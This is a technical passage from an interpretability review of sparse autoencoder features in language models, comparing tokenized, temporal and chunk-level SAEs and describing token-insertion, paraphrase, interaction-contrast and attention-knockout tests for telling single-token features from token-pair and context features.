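At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active features. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality 6 to 10 times faster. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, replacing the layer 12 activations with a tokenized SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 4.5%, compared with 7.6% for an ordinary SAE. Both SAEs were trained only briefly.

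The features also changed, with fewer than 5% responding strongly to any single token read alone. This figure is only loosely comparable with the 76%, because it counts only strong activations and the dictionaries were half the size. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, average complexity on a five-point scale rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs, but the ordinary public SAE already scored 2.5.

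Some of the new features look like token-pair features. The *Tokenized SAEs* post sorts about 25 features from one dictionary by hand and labels seven as bigrams or skip-grams. One fires on "shown that", "found that" and "revealed that", another on a number followed by a unit such as "feet", and a third on "to … and" with any token in between. These labels come from reading examples, which doesn't establish that the feature needs both parts of the pattern to fire. The post also gives no comparable list for an ordinary SAE.

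A truncation test in the same post is more informative. It keeps only the last $n$ tokens of a text and finds the smallest $n$ at which a feature reaches 90% of its maximum activation. Tokenized SAEs had more features that needed at least three tokens than ordinary SAEs did. The test measures how far back a feature's context reaches, but a feature that needs five tokens may depend on a topic or phrase rather than a particular token pair.

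The table triples the total size of the GPT-2 SAEs, and with the table, between 10% and 50% of the features in layers 5 to 10 never fired. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending it to n-grams. That could make stored pair features harder to find, because a table entry for "social security" would remove much of the reason for the SAE to learn a feature for it.

### Temporal SAEs and learned persistence

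Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, try to make some features stay active across neighbouring tokens. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level features and leave the other 80% for low-level ones. Training has three parts:

1. The high-level features reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves.
2. The full dictionary reconstructs it again, so the low-level features learn what the high-level ones missed.
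3. A contrastive loss makes the high-level activations at one token similar to those at the preceding token, and less similar to those from other texts in the batch.

For a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, with $z_t^{(i)}$ the high-level activations at the later token of pair $i$ and $s$ the cosine similarity, one half of the contrastive loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}$$

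The other half is the same comparison in the opposite direction. Without the comparison with other texts, features that never changed would also meet the similarity requirement.

This loss discourages stored pair features in the high-level group. Suppose a topic feature has activation 3 at both "social" and "security", and a pair feature has activation 4 at "security" only. The high-level activations are (3, 0) and (3, 4), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Without the pair feature, the similarity would be 1. Training therefore tends to push the pair feature into the low-level group, where it is trained with the same reconstruction objective as in an ordinary SAE.

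The results fit this expectation. On Gemma-2-2B, the temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance in the activations, and a BatchTopK SAE explained 76%. Probes (simple classifiers trained on the features) were more accurate at identifying the subject of a text and the passage a token came from, and only slightly less accurate on parts of speech. High-level features had descriptions such as "worship and spiritual practices". When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy rose by 0.11 on identifying the passage and fell by 0.10 on syntax.

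Not every study finds the separation between the groups. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained their own temporal SAEs and found no clear difference in how long the two groups' signals lasted. On Pythia-160M, their high-level features changed more abruptly than the low-level ones, the reverse of what Bhalla and colleagues reported for the same model.

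Luo and colleagues' alternative learns a separate persistence $\lambda_j$ for each feature. If $a_t$ is the ordinary activation of feature $j$ at position $t$, the decoder uses a running state $h_t$, which moves part of the way from its previous value towards $a_t$:

$$h_t=h_{t-1}+(1-\lambda_j)(a_t-h_{t-1})$$

With $\lambda_j=0.5$, half the state remains after one more token, and with the maximum of 0.999, half remains after about 690 tokens. Most features had short learned timescales and responded to local patterns such as letters or substrings. A small fraction had long ones, and the slowest features predicted the current subject almost as well as features chosen with subject labels.

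Persistence doesn't create pair features either. Each feature carries forward only its own activation. A feature for "social" can remain active at "security", but the decoder adds its contribution to that of the "security" feature. Persistence also makes a feature harder to classify from its state, because the state can be positive at a token that didn't activate the feature.

### Chunk-level SAEs

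The chunk-level SAEs in the September 2026 work do not reconstruct each token separately. For dialogue, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) had already reconstructed the average activation over a whole turn. A language model judged that the resulting features described a turn's general character more completely than per-token features did.

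Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, apply the idea to ordinary text. They take two adjacent chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, run the model on each separately, and average the activations within each chunk to get $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. An SAE encodes the average in one of three ways:

- Mean-Chunk encodes $\mu_A$ and reconstructs $\mu_A$.
- Cross-Chunk encodes $\mu_A$ and predicts $\mu_B$, then does the same in reverse. Details found in only one chunk are of little use for this.
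- Joint-Chunk reconstructs $\mu_A$ from the whole dictionary and predicts $\mu_B$ from half of it.

Wang and colleagues compared Mean-Chunk SAEs with token-level SAEs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens of text. A language model judged whether each of 1,000 random features stood for a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. The pass rate was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk, 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for a temporal SAE. A feature can fail this test without being token-level, so the failure rate of about 83% for BatchTopK doesn't measure how common single-token features are.

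The chunk-level features also relied less on particular words. Given a passage, Cross-Chunk ranked another passage from the same document in the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE. The two passages shared few words. Wang and colleagues also removed cue words such as "wait" from passages in which someone abandons one plan for another. Mean-Chunk detected 66% of these edited passages, while each of the token-level SAEs detected under 5%. With the original wording, the temporal SAE had the best overall recall for reasoning passages.

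Averaging suppresses the evidence needed to identify a pair feature. A direction with strength 4 at one position adds only 0.03 to the average of a 128-token chunk. If attention has stored "social security" at the second word, the average retains a trace of it but loses its position. A chunk-level feature might respond when two words occur in the same chunk, but its single activation can't show which positions interacted.

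### Separating predictable from new information

Lubana and colleagues keep a code for every token but split it in two. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, first uses a learned attention layer to predict part of the current activation from earlier ones. An SAE then encodes the remainder:

$$x_t\approx D z_{p,t}+D z_{n,t},\qquad z_{n,t}=\sigma\big(D^\top(x_t-Dz_{p,t})\big)$$

The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, $z_{p,t}$ is the predictable code, and $z_{n,t}$ is the new code. The function $\sigma$ keeps only the largest activations, so the new code is sparse, while the predictable one can be dense.

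On Gemma-2-2B, the predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by vector length but explained 11% to 17% of the variance. The new part explained 64% to 66% of the variance. The two measures differ because a large component that hardly changes adds length but explains little variance.

The predictable codes grouped the tokens of a story by event, while the new codes behaved much like an ordinary SAE's. The predictable codes also reflected the correct reading of sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. Lubana and colleagues found that the method reconstructed about as well as standard SAEs. Luo and colleagues found the method less accurate than their persistent SAEs at an equivalent budget, even though its attention module has about a billion parameters.

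Of the methods here, this one comes closest to separating a token's contribution from its context's, but it doesn't isolate token pairs. The attention layer is part of the analysis tool, so its weights don't show which positions the language model combined. The method can also split a pair. At "security" in "social security", information about "social" may be predictable from the earlier position, while the identity of "security" is new. The new code could then lack a feature that needs both tokens, even if the model uses that feature.

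## Inserting tokens into unrelated text and rewording the original

Researchers measure purity and firing rates on unedited text, where a word and its usual subject tend to appear together. A feature that fires on "wait" in worked mathematics problems might respond to the word itself or to the change of plan it often introduces. To tell which, a researcher can put "wait" into a passage that contains no change of plan, or describe a change of plan without using the word. Ma and colleagues made both kinds of edit to test features that seemed to detect reasoning.

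### How the insertion test works

The candidates came from a comparison of two collections of text. One contained written-out reasoning, either about hard mathematics problems (the s1K-1.1 dataset) or about general questions (General Inquiry). The other was ordinary text from the Pile, a large public corpus. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from each and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of their pooled standard deviation $s$:

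$$d=\frac{\bar a_1-\bar a_2}{s}$$

The 100 features with the largest $d$ between reasoning and ordinary text became the candidates. The insertion test then has four steps:

1. Compute the feature's mean activation on each token in the reasoning text, and do the same for bigrams that occur at least three times and trigrams (three-token sequences) that occur at least twice.
2. Insert the top-ranked items into ordinary passages. Some strategies insert three single tokens, for example at the start, scattered through the text or in place of random words. Others insert two bigrams, one trigram, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. There are eight strategies in all.
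3. Calculate Cohen's d between the feature's highest activations in 500 edited passages and in 500 unedited ones.
4. Label the feature by the largest $d$ that any strategy produced.

| Largest d | Label | Chance that an edited passage scores higher than an unedited one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven | At least 71% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 64% to 71% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 56% to 64% |
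| Under 0.2 | Context-dependent | Under 56% |

The percentages assume that both sets of activations follow bell curves of equal width. Real activations rarely do, but the percentages still show roughly how small a "weak" effect is. The labels also require statistical significance, but with 500 passages in each group, a $d$ of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.002, so in practice the cutoffs on $d$ determine the label.

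### How many candidates responded

Ma and colleagues ran the test in 22 configurations. The 45–90% range comes from the 14 main ones and counts all three token-driven labels. The other eight used additional models or different ways of ranking the candidates, and including them widens the range to 43–96%.

| Model | Configurations | Token-driven | Any of the three token-driven labels |
|---|---|---|---|
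| Gemma-3-12B | 6 | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6 | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 1–2% | 43–56% |
| Gemma-3-4B, other rankings | 2 | 59–65% | 95–96% |

The combined figure hides large differences between models. In Gemma-2-2B, about half of the candidates responded to inserted tokens, but hardly any responded strongly.

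Cohen's $d$ also doesn't measure how strongly a feature fires relative to its usual peak. Suppose a feature reaches 10 on reasoning text and is always 0 on ordinary text, and inserting tokens into ordinary text raises it to between 0.1 and 0.3. Its $d$ would be about 5 because the activations barely vary within each group, even though they would reach only 1% to 3% of the feature's usual peak after the insertion.

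Ma and colleagues compared absolute activations for one configuration, Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 with the mathematics dataset. The mean rose from 417 on unedited text to 550 after insertion, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But a few very active features can dominate the mean. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. For a typical feature, then, the inserted tokens probably account for only part of the response.

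Inserting three stray words disrupts a passage, and some features may respond to the disruption itself. Comparing the result with unedited text can't separate that response from a response to the particular tokens inserted. Inserting other tokens of similar frequency in the same places would show how much of the effect is specific to the feature's own tokens.

### Separating single tokens from pairs

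The labels can't distinguish token-level features from token-pair features, because they keep only the strongest effect. A feature that needs a bigram gets the same label as one that needs a single word. This table gives invented values of $d$ for four features:

| Feature | Single token | Bigram | Trigram | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "security" in any setting | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Token-driven |
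| "security" after "social" | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Token-driven |
| "day" at the end of "at the end of the day" | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Context-dependent |
| Passages about law | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Context-dependent |

Reporting each strategy separately distinguishes the two "security" features. A large bigram effect isn't enough to tell them apart, since the general "security" feature also responds to "social security". They differ in how much larger the bigram's effect is than the effect of either word alone. The features for the phrase about "day" and the legal topic still look alike, and separating them would require longer insertions.

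The only published breakdown by strategy covers the same Gemma-3-12B configuration. Putting three tokens at the start of the passage had the largest effect for 69.7% of features, followed by inserting bigrams, replacing words and inserting trigrams. Ma and colleagues conclude that the presence of a token is usually enough to activate a feature. The breakdown only weakly supports this, because 55 of the 100 features in that configuration were context-dependent, and for those the "best" strategy was only the largest of eight negligible effects.

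Tokens placed at the start also sit next to one another. If a feature's top tokens include "social" and "security", inserting both can recreate the phrase by accident. For the purpose of telling pairs from single tokens, the test therefore needs some changes:

- Insert one token at a time, and use the same number of insertions for single tokens and bigrams, because each insertion is another chance for the feature to fire.
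- Record the activation at the inserted token. The highest activation in the passage may come from a later word whose context the insertion has changed.
- Compare the result with the feature's usual activation on that token, as well as with unedited text.

A feature that activates more strongly on a bigram than on either word alone is only a candidate pair feature, because the two words' effects might simply add. Checking this requires controlled swaps of one token.

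### Rewording the original text

In the second stage, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, looked for counterexamples to the link between reasoning and each feature labelled context-dependent. It received the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating passages, with the activation at each token, and proposed a description of what the feature detects. In each round, it wrote five texts that fitted the description but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the original passages meant to keep the reasoning but change the wording.

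A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature above $0.5M$, where $M$ is the feature's highest activation on the original passages. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below $0.05M$. The search ended after three of each or after ten rounds, and the language model then classified the feature using all the results.

Ma and colleagues tested 248 context-dependent features from the main configurations and 126 from the others, and the language model classified all of them as responding to something other than reasoning. One feature in Gemma-3-4B fired equally strongly on a plan for a calculation and on text that began "First, I need to wipe the table."

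The test was strict because the search could try 50 paraphrases and needed only three failures. A feature that survived 90% of paraphrases would still have about an 89% chance of failing at least three times in 50 attempts. But three quarters of the 153 features whose search lengths Ma and colleagues report failed within two rounds, or ten paraphrases.

Some of the generated texts are poor tests of reasoning. One original passage planned, step by step, how to discuss the ethics of AI. Its supposed paraphrase only stated that the risks are greatest during data collection, so a feature for planning should not have activated on it. Another text, supposedly without reasoning, showed someone working out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom. These examples weaken the claim that no feature tracks reasoning, but they still show that many features depend on particular wording.

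Paraphrasing usually changes many words at once, so it can't show which of them the feature depends on. The language model's written descriptions don't reliably identify those words either. It described two features as detecting the phrase "First, I need to" and firing on "I", but the activation at "I" can't depend on "need to", which comes later. At most it depends on "First", the comma and "I", so both features are candidates for stored pair features.

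The first stage labelled both features context-dependent, even though inserting a trigram could have reproduced those three tokens. The test may have inserted a different trigram, or the features may activate only when the phrase starts a sentence. Publishing the inserted trigram and its effect for each feature would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might pick up cue words instead of reasoning. They model the activation on a reasoning passage as

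$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue present in every such passage, such as "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between one wording of the reasoning and another. It is random, spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions and has an average squared length of 1, so $b$ sets its strength.

The dictionary $W$ contains exactly these $k$ directions, all at right angles, which is the best case for the SAE. The activations $z$ minimise the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty with weight $\lambda$:

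$$\|h-Wz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

Because the directions are at right angles, each one has its own solution. The penalty shrinks every component of $h$ by $\lambda/2$ and removes any component smaller than that. The cue is a single component, so it loses $\lambda/2$ only once. The varied content consists of $k-1$ components with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, and as $k$ grows, nearly all of them fall below the threshold. The theorem bounds the expected squared length that survives:

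$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_{2:k}\|_2^2\le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, let $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, so the threshold is 0.25 and the cue keeps an activation of 0.75. If the varied content spreads over four directions, its typical component is 0.5, and about 42% of its squared length survives. If it spreads over 100 directions, its typical component is 0.1, and only about 0.2% survives, which is below the bound of 1.4%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK, where the share of the varied content that a fixed number of active features can capture shrinks as $k$ grows.

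The theorem favours stable directions, which need not correspond to single words. If all the ways of describing a change of plan shared one direction, that direction would survive just as "wait" does. A direction for "social security" would survive too, so the theorem gives no reason to expect single-token features over stored pair features. It also takes the dictionary as given, without covering how training finds it. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and they don't rule out that reasoning is spread across many features or that a single feature mixes reasoning with cues.

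### Other reasons a feature can go silent

A feature can drop out after rewording even if it doesn't depend on a particular word. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) measured a baseline for this in Gemma-3-27B. Across 300 sentences, the features active before and after paraphrasing had a mean overlap of 0.63, measured as shared features divided by all features active in either version. If both versions activate the same number of features, about 23% of the original ones drop out.

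Some of these losses come from the SAE's activation rule. TopK keeps only the $k$ most active features, so a feature can disappear when another feature's activation rises slightly above its own. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on its paraphrases. In GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered this rate from 64.5% to 49.7% for rare features, while quadrupling the dictionary's width changed it very little.

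Features whose scores were nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. If a feature in a TopK SAE fails a paraphrase test but its score before the cutoff is applied falls only slightly, the failure is therefore weak evidence that the feature depends on the original wording. This problem probably matters less for the paraphrases that Ma and colleagues used, because they started from each feature's strongest activations.

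### Controlled rewrites and gradients

Wang and colleagues designed a more controlled version of the rewording test for their chunk-level SAEs. For each of five kinds of reasoning, such as planning and backtracking, they used 400 generated passages to choose one feature per SAE and kept 100 for testing. They set the threshold so that the feature fired on at most 5% of ordinary documents before having a language model write two versions of each test passage, one that kept the reasoning but removed the cue words and one that did the reverse.

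Because the features and thresholds were fixed in advance, the test measures how often the features fail instead of searching for failures. Token-level SAEs detected backtracking in under 5% of the passages reworded to remove its cues. Their features were allowed to fire on up to 5% of ordinary documents, so they did no better than the allowed false alarm rate.

The comparison favours the chunk-level SAEs, however, because the rewrites removed the words that had activated the token-level features, and the versions without reasoning deliberately kept such words. The scoring also matters. A token-level feature's highest activation decides whether it has detected a passage, so a single word can be enough. When Wang and colleagues averaged BatchTopK activations over 128-token chunks before scoring, the share of original backtracking passages that the feature detected fell by 31 percentage points,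 but the share of passages with cue words and no backtracking that it rejected rose by 24 points.

Gradients offer a cross-check without any rewriting. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, calculate how much a feature's activation $z$ at the last position responds to small changes in the input embedding $x_t$ at each position $t$. They turn these influences into shares and take the entropy:

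$$p_t=\frac{\|\partial z/\partial x_t\|^2}{\sum_{l}\|\partial z/\partial x_l\|^2},\qquad H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 bits if only one token matters, 1 bit if two tokens matter equally, and 7 bits if 128 do. Lin and colleagues randomly paired context-dependent reasoning features with token-driven ones, and the context-dependent feature had the higher entropy in 73% to 84% of pairs. Across features, entropy correlated at −0.46 with the response to inserted tokens and at 0.27 with the paraphrase measure.

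Entropy is less helpful for identifying pair features. Lin and colleagues group bigram features with token-level ones because both depend on nearby text. An entropy near 1 bit could indicate a pair, but it wouldn't distinguish a feature that needs both tokens from one that simply adds their effects. Entropy also rises with depth until about the middle layers, so features should be compared within the same layer.

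### The case for reasoning features from steering

Other researchers defend reasoning features by amplifying them and measuring the effect. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for features active around words associated with reasoning. Amplifying these features raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the written reasoning 20.5% longer. They also found the features only in models with reasoning capabilities. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a method that selects features that promote keywords for a particular strategy, then ranks them by how well they control the model. Steering with these features redirected some failing solutions and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

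These features are useful for controlling a model, but that doesn't establish what triggers them. Making a model write "wait" more often may cause it to check its work, even if the feature only represents the word. A feature for "wait" used to begin a check might appear only in models that have learned to write long solutions.

Gains from steering also need to be compared with gains from random features. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, Lin and colleagues raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by 4.6 points with high-entropy features, 3.8 with low-entropy features and 3.6 with random ones. Most of the 4.6-point gain therefore didn't depend on choosing features that respond to a wide context.

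The steering experiment by Ma and colleagues is weak evidence in the other direction. They amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Two of the three results are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so amplifying the features may have disrupted the model's answers more generally.

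They tried only one steering strength, and a feature's effect can change with strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose top examples were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature moderately produced a contemplative, philosophical voice instead, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared.

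## Replacing one token at a time and blocking attention

A researcher can test whether a feature needs one token or two together by replacing each token separately instead of rewording the whole text. Blocking attention between the two positions then shows where in the model information from the earlier token arrives.

### Four matched inputs

Suppose a feature fires on "security" in "The report covers social security in detail." The test runs the model on this sentence and on three variants, which have "social research", "local security" or "local research" in place of the phrase. Each time, the researcher records the feature's activation at the second word of the phrase. Let $f_{11}$ be the activation with both original words, $f_{10}$ with only the earlier one, $f_{01}$ with only the later one, and $f_{00}$ with neither. The interaction contrast is

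$$C=f_{11}-f_{10}-f_{01}+f_{00}$$

This equals the effect of "social" before "security", $f_{11}-f_{01}$, minus its effect before "research", $f_{10}-f_{00}$. If "social" adds the same amount in both cases, the contrast is zero. The table gives invented activations for five features:

| Feature | Both | Earlier only | Later only | Neither | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the earlier token | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
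| Needs the later token | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds the two effects | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs both tokens | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Needs either token | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |

Three of the five features have a contrast of zero, so the four activations should always accompany it.

All four inputs are necessary because a test that only removes inputs, or only restores them, can miss a dependence. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows this for connections between model components, which it classifies as AND, OR and ADDER gates. Removing inputs one at a time can miss an OR gate, because the remaining input is enough to activate it. Restoring them one at a time can miss an AND gate, because neither input has an effect alone. Inserting single tokens into unrelated text can miss a dependence for the same reason, since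 "security" by itself won't activate a feature that also needs "social".

### The contrast before and after the threshold

As in the "COVID-19" example, an SAE's threshold can make a feature activate only when both tokens are present, even if the model never combined them. The interaction contrast can reveal this. Suppose the encoder receives 1.0 from "social", which attention has carried forward, and 1.2 from "security" at the current position, and its bias is −1.5.

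| Input | Before the ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1.0 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "social research" | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| "local security" | 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
| "local research" | −1.5 | 0 |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | 0.7 |

This feature activates exactly as a pair feature would, but the two contributions to it simply add before the ReLU. The model only put both facts in the residual stream, without combining them. The dictionary's threshold makes the feature fire only when both are present.

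Now suppose an MLP neuron in an earlier layer detects the phrase and writes a new direction, which contributes 2.2 to the encoder. The four values before the ReLU are 0.7, −1.5, −1.5 and −1.5, so their contrast is 2.2. The activations are still 0.7, 0, 0 and 0, so their contrast can't show whether the model or the dictionary made the conjunction.

The contrast before the ReLU isn't enough either. If the bias in the first example were 0, this contrast would still be zero, even though either word alone would activate the feature. A researcher needs the contrast after the ReLU to establish what the feature responds to, and the contrast before it to establish whether the model had already combined the tokens along the encoder's direction.

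Training encourages an SAE to form such conjunctions itself. *A is for Absorption* (2024) explains that the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active instead of two. An SAE can therefore merge the direction for "starts with S" into its feature for the word "short", and the general feature then does not activate on that word. Using a single feature for a common phrase such as "social security" can reduce the penalty in a similar way.

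A nonzero contrast before the threshold can come from attention as well as from an MLP. Suppose "social" contributes 1.0 when the later word is "security" but only 0.2 when it is "research", because the query at "research" matches it less well. The value for "social research" is then −1.3, and the contrast is 0.8. For an SAE that reads the residual stream without rescaling it, the contrast divides exactly among the layers that wrote to the stream:

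$$C_{\text{pre}}=\sum_c w_m\cdot\big(o_c^{11}-o_c^{10}-o_c^{01}+o_c^{00}\big)$$

Here $o_c$ is the output of attention or MLP layer $c$ at the later position, and $w_m$ is the feature's encoder vector. The embedding depends only on the later token, so its term is zero. The earliest layer with a clearly nonzero term is the first to contribute a combination of the two tokens to this feature. Normalisation inside the model can also produce small nonzero terms, so it helps to compare the terms with those for a pair of words that does not activate the feature.

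Other activation rules give different results. A JumpReLU feature keeps its whole value once it passes the threshold. With no bias and a threshold of 1.5, the example gives activations of 2.2, 0, 0 and 0, so the contrast is 2.2 after the threshold and still zero before it. In a TopK SAE, replacing a word can also set a feature's activation to zero when the feature's own score hasn't changed.

Values close to the threshold are common. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put adjectives before 200 nouns, as in "yellow shovel", and checked which features stayed active on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of them switched off. Many of these had also been active in earlier layers, and about 80% of that group had values near zero on the noun before the threshold was applied, while few had strongly negative values. A general "security" feature could switch off after "local"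 in the same way and look like a feature for "social security", even though its value before the threshold has barely changed.

### Choosing replacements and contexts

A replacement should have the same number of tokens as the original, so that later positions don't shift. It should also fit the grammar and be about as common. Random noise is a poor substitute for a real word. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can still recover its answer if the noise is too weak, while strong noise may disrupt the model generally. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows that, for single neurons, setting a value to zero or to its average removes a different amount of signal on each prompt, whereas using a value from a matched prompt removes a known amount.

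The contrast also depends on which replacement words the researcher chooses. If the feature in the example had an activation of 0.5 on "national security", replacing "social" with "national" would reduce the contrast from 0.7 to 0.2. The feature would then respond to a family of phrases, most strongly to "social security". Testing several replacements for each word and reporting the results separately would reveal this. Some replacements can produce hard negatives, which are real phrases that share a word with the target.

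No fixed number of contexts is enough for every feature. Kulumba and colleagues averaged most of their measurements over 100 prompts, with five noise samples for each. A comparable design for a pair feature would use 100 sentences and five replacements for each word. Each sentence needs one run with both original words and five runs for each of the other three conditions, which makes 1,600 short runs in total. If the contrast has a standard deviation of 0.5 across sentences, its average has a standard error of 0.05. This standard error counts each sentence as one observation and applies only to the replacement words used.

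The average can hide differences between sentences. A mean contrast of 0.35 might reflect a value near 0.35 in every sentence, or 0.7 in half of them and zero in the rest. The sentences also shouldn't be chosen from the feature's top activations, because that would inflate $f_{11}$. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) guarded against a similar bias in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, a study of models that answer questions about images. They used 200 pairs of inputs to rank attention heads and 100 to decide how many to keep, then measured the effects on 500 others.

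### Varying distance and order

To test the effect of distance, the researcher inserts words between the two words, as in "social and economic security", and repeats all four inputs at each distance. Removing the same number of tokens from the start of the text keeps the later word at the same position. A contrast that vanishes as soon as the words are separated suggests that the feature responds to a fixed phrase, while a slow decline is more consistent with a head that attends to the earlier word anywhere nearby.

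When the researcher reverses the order, they have to measure the feature at "social", which is now the later word. If the feature fires there too, it responds to the pair in either order.

In longer phrases, the order of tokens within words can matter much more than the order of the words. Kulumba and colleagues studied a model trained to switch from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. The phrase worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, at least 96% of the time in four of the other five word orders, and 69.8% of the time when the words were fully reversed. But when they scrambled the phrase's nine tokens across word boundaries, the heads that had assembled the trigger had almost no effect.

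### Blocking attention layer by layer

The contrast establishes a dependence on both tokens, but not the route by which the earlier one affects the later position. Attention knockout tests the route directly. At the reading position $i$, it changes the score for the earlier position $j$ before the softmax:

$$s_{ij}\leftarrow-\infty$$

The weight $A_{ij}$ becomes zero, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to 1. For a feature, the test can proceed as follows:

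1. Block the connection in every head of every layer that comes before the SAE. If the activation doesn't change, the feature doesn't require this direct connection.
2. If the feature falls silent, repeat the test with a window of a few layers and move the window through the model.
3. Narrow the window to single layers, then to single heads.
4. Block the later position's attention to some other token that receives a similar weight, as a control.

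The control is necessary because blocking a connection also increases the attention weights on the remaining tokens. In the "COVID-19" example, the head at the hyphen gave weights of 0.88 to "COVID" and 0.12 to the hyphen itself. Blocking the connection to "COVID" raises the hyphen's weight to 1, so the head copies about eight times as much from it. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar control, comparing the effect of blocking an item's connection to its associated cultural identity with the effect of blocking its connection to an unrelated one.

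*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) blocked attention in windows of layers to find which layers of a model read the names of answer options. The model, Laya, chooses among options that each have a name and a description, and it calculates a score at a marker token in front of each option. When Khan and colleagues moved the names to the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name instead of the description on 66.9% of 320 questions. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this to 16.2%. With the names in their original places, accuracy stayed at about 90% under the same block. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the other options or the text had no effect.

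The result also held on two kinds of question that Khan and colleagues hadn't used to choose the layers, where the rate fell from 75.0% to 19.4%. They had predicted that the model would read names in the first third of its layers, so testing only the most plausible layers could easily miss the right ones. Laya can attend in both directions, and the experiment measured its answers instead of an SAE feature, but the same procedure applies to a feature's activation.

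No single head was responsible. The largest effect from one head was 8.8 percentage points, and the ten most important heads accounted for 29% of the summed effect. The rank correlation between average attention weights and causal effects was 0.73 across layers but only 0.01 across heads. Attention weights can therefore help in choosing which layers to block first, but they are of little use for choosing individual heads.

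Blocking attention also silences features that depend only on the earlier token, such as "token after 'Mary'", so it can't replace the interaction contrast. It also doesn't show what information passes through a connection, as *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) points out, and it misses pairs that a model combines through tables of stored vectors. For an SAE trained on one attention layer's output, a researcher can trace an activation to its source tokens without blocking anything.

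### Indirect routes

In a standard left-to-right transformer, information can move between adjacent tokens such as "social" and "security" only through the direct connection, because no position between them can pass it on. If three tokens separate the pair, there are eight routes, including the direct one. Each stop along a route requires another attention layer.

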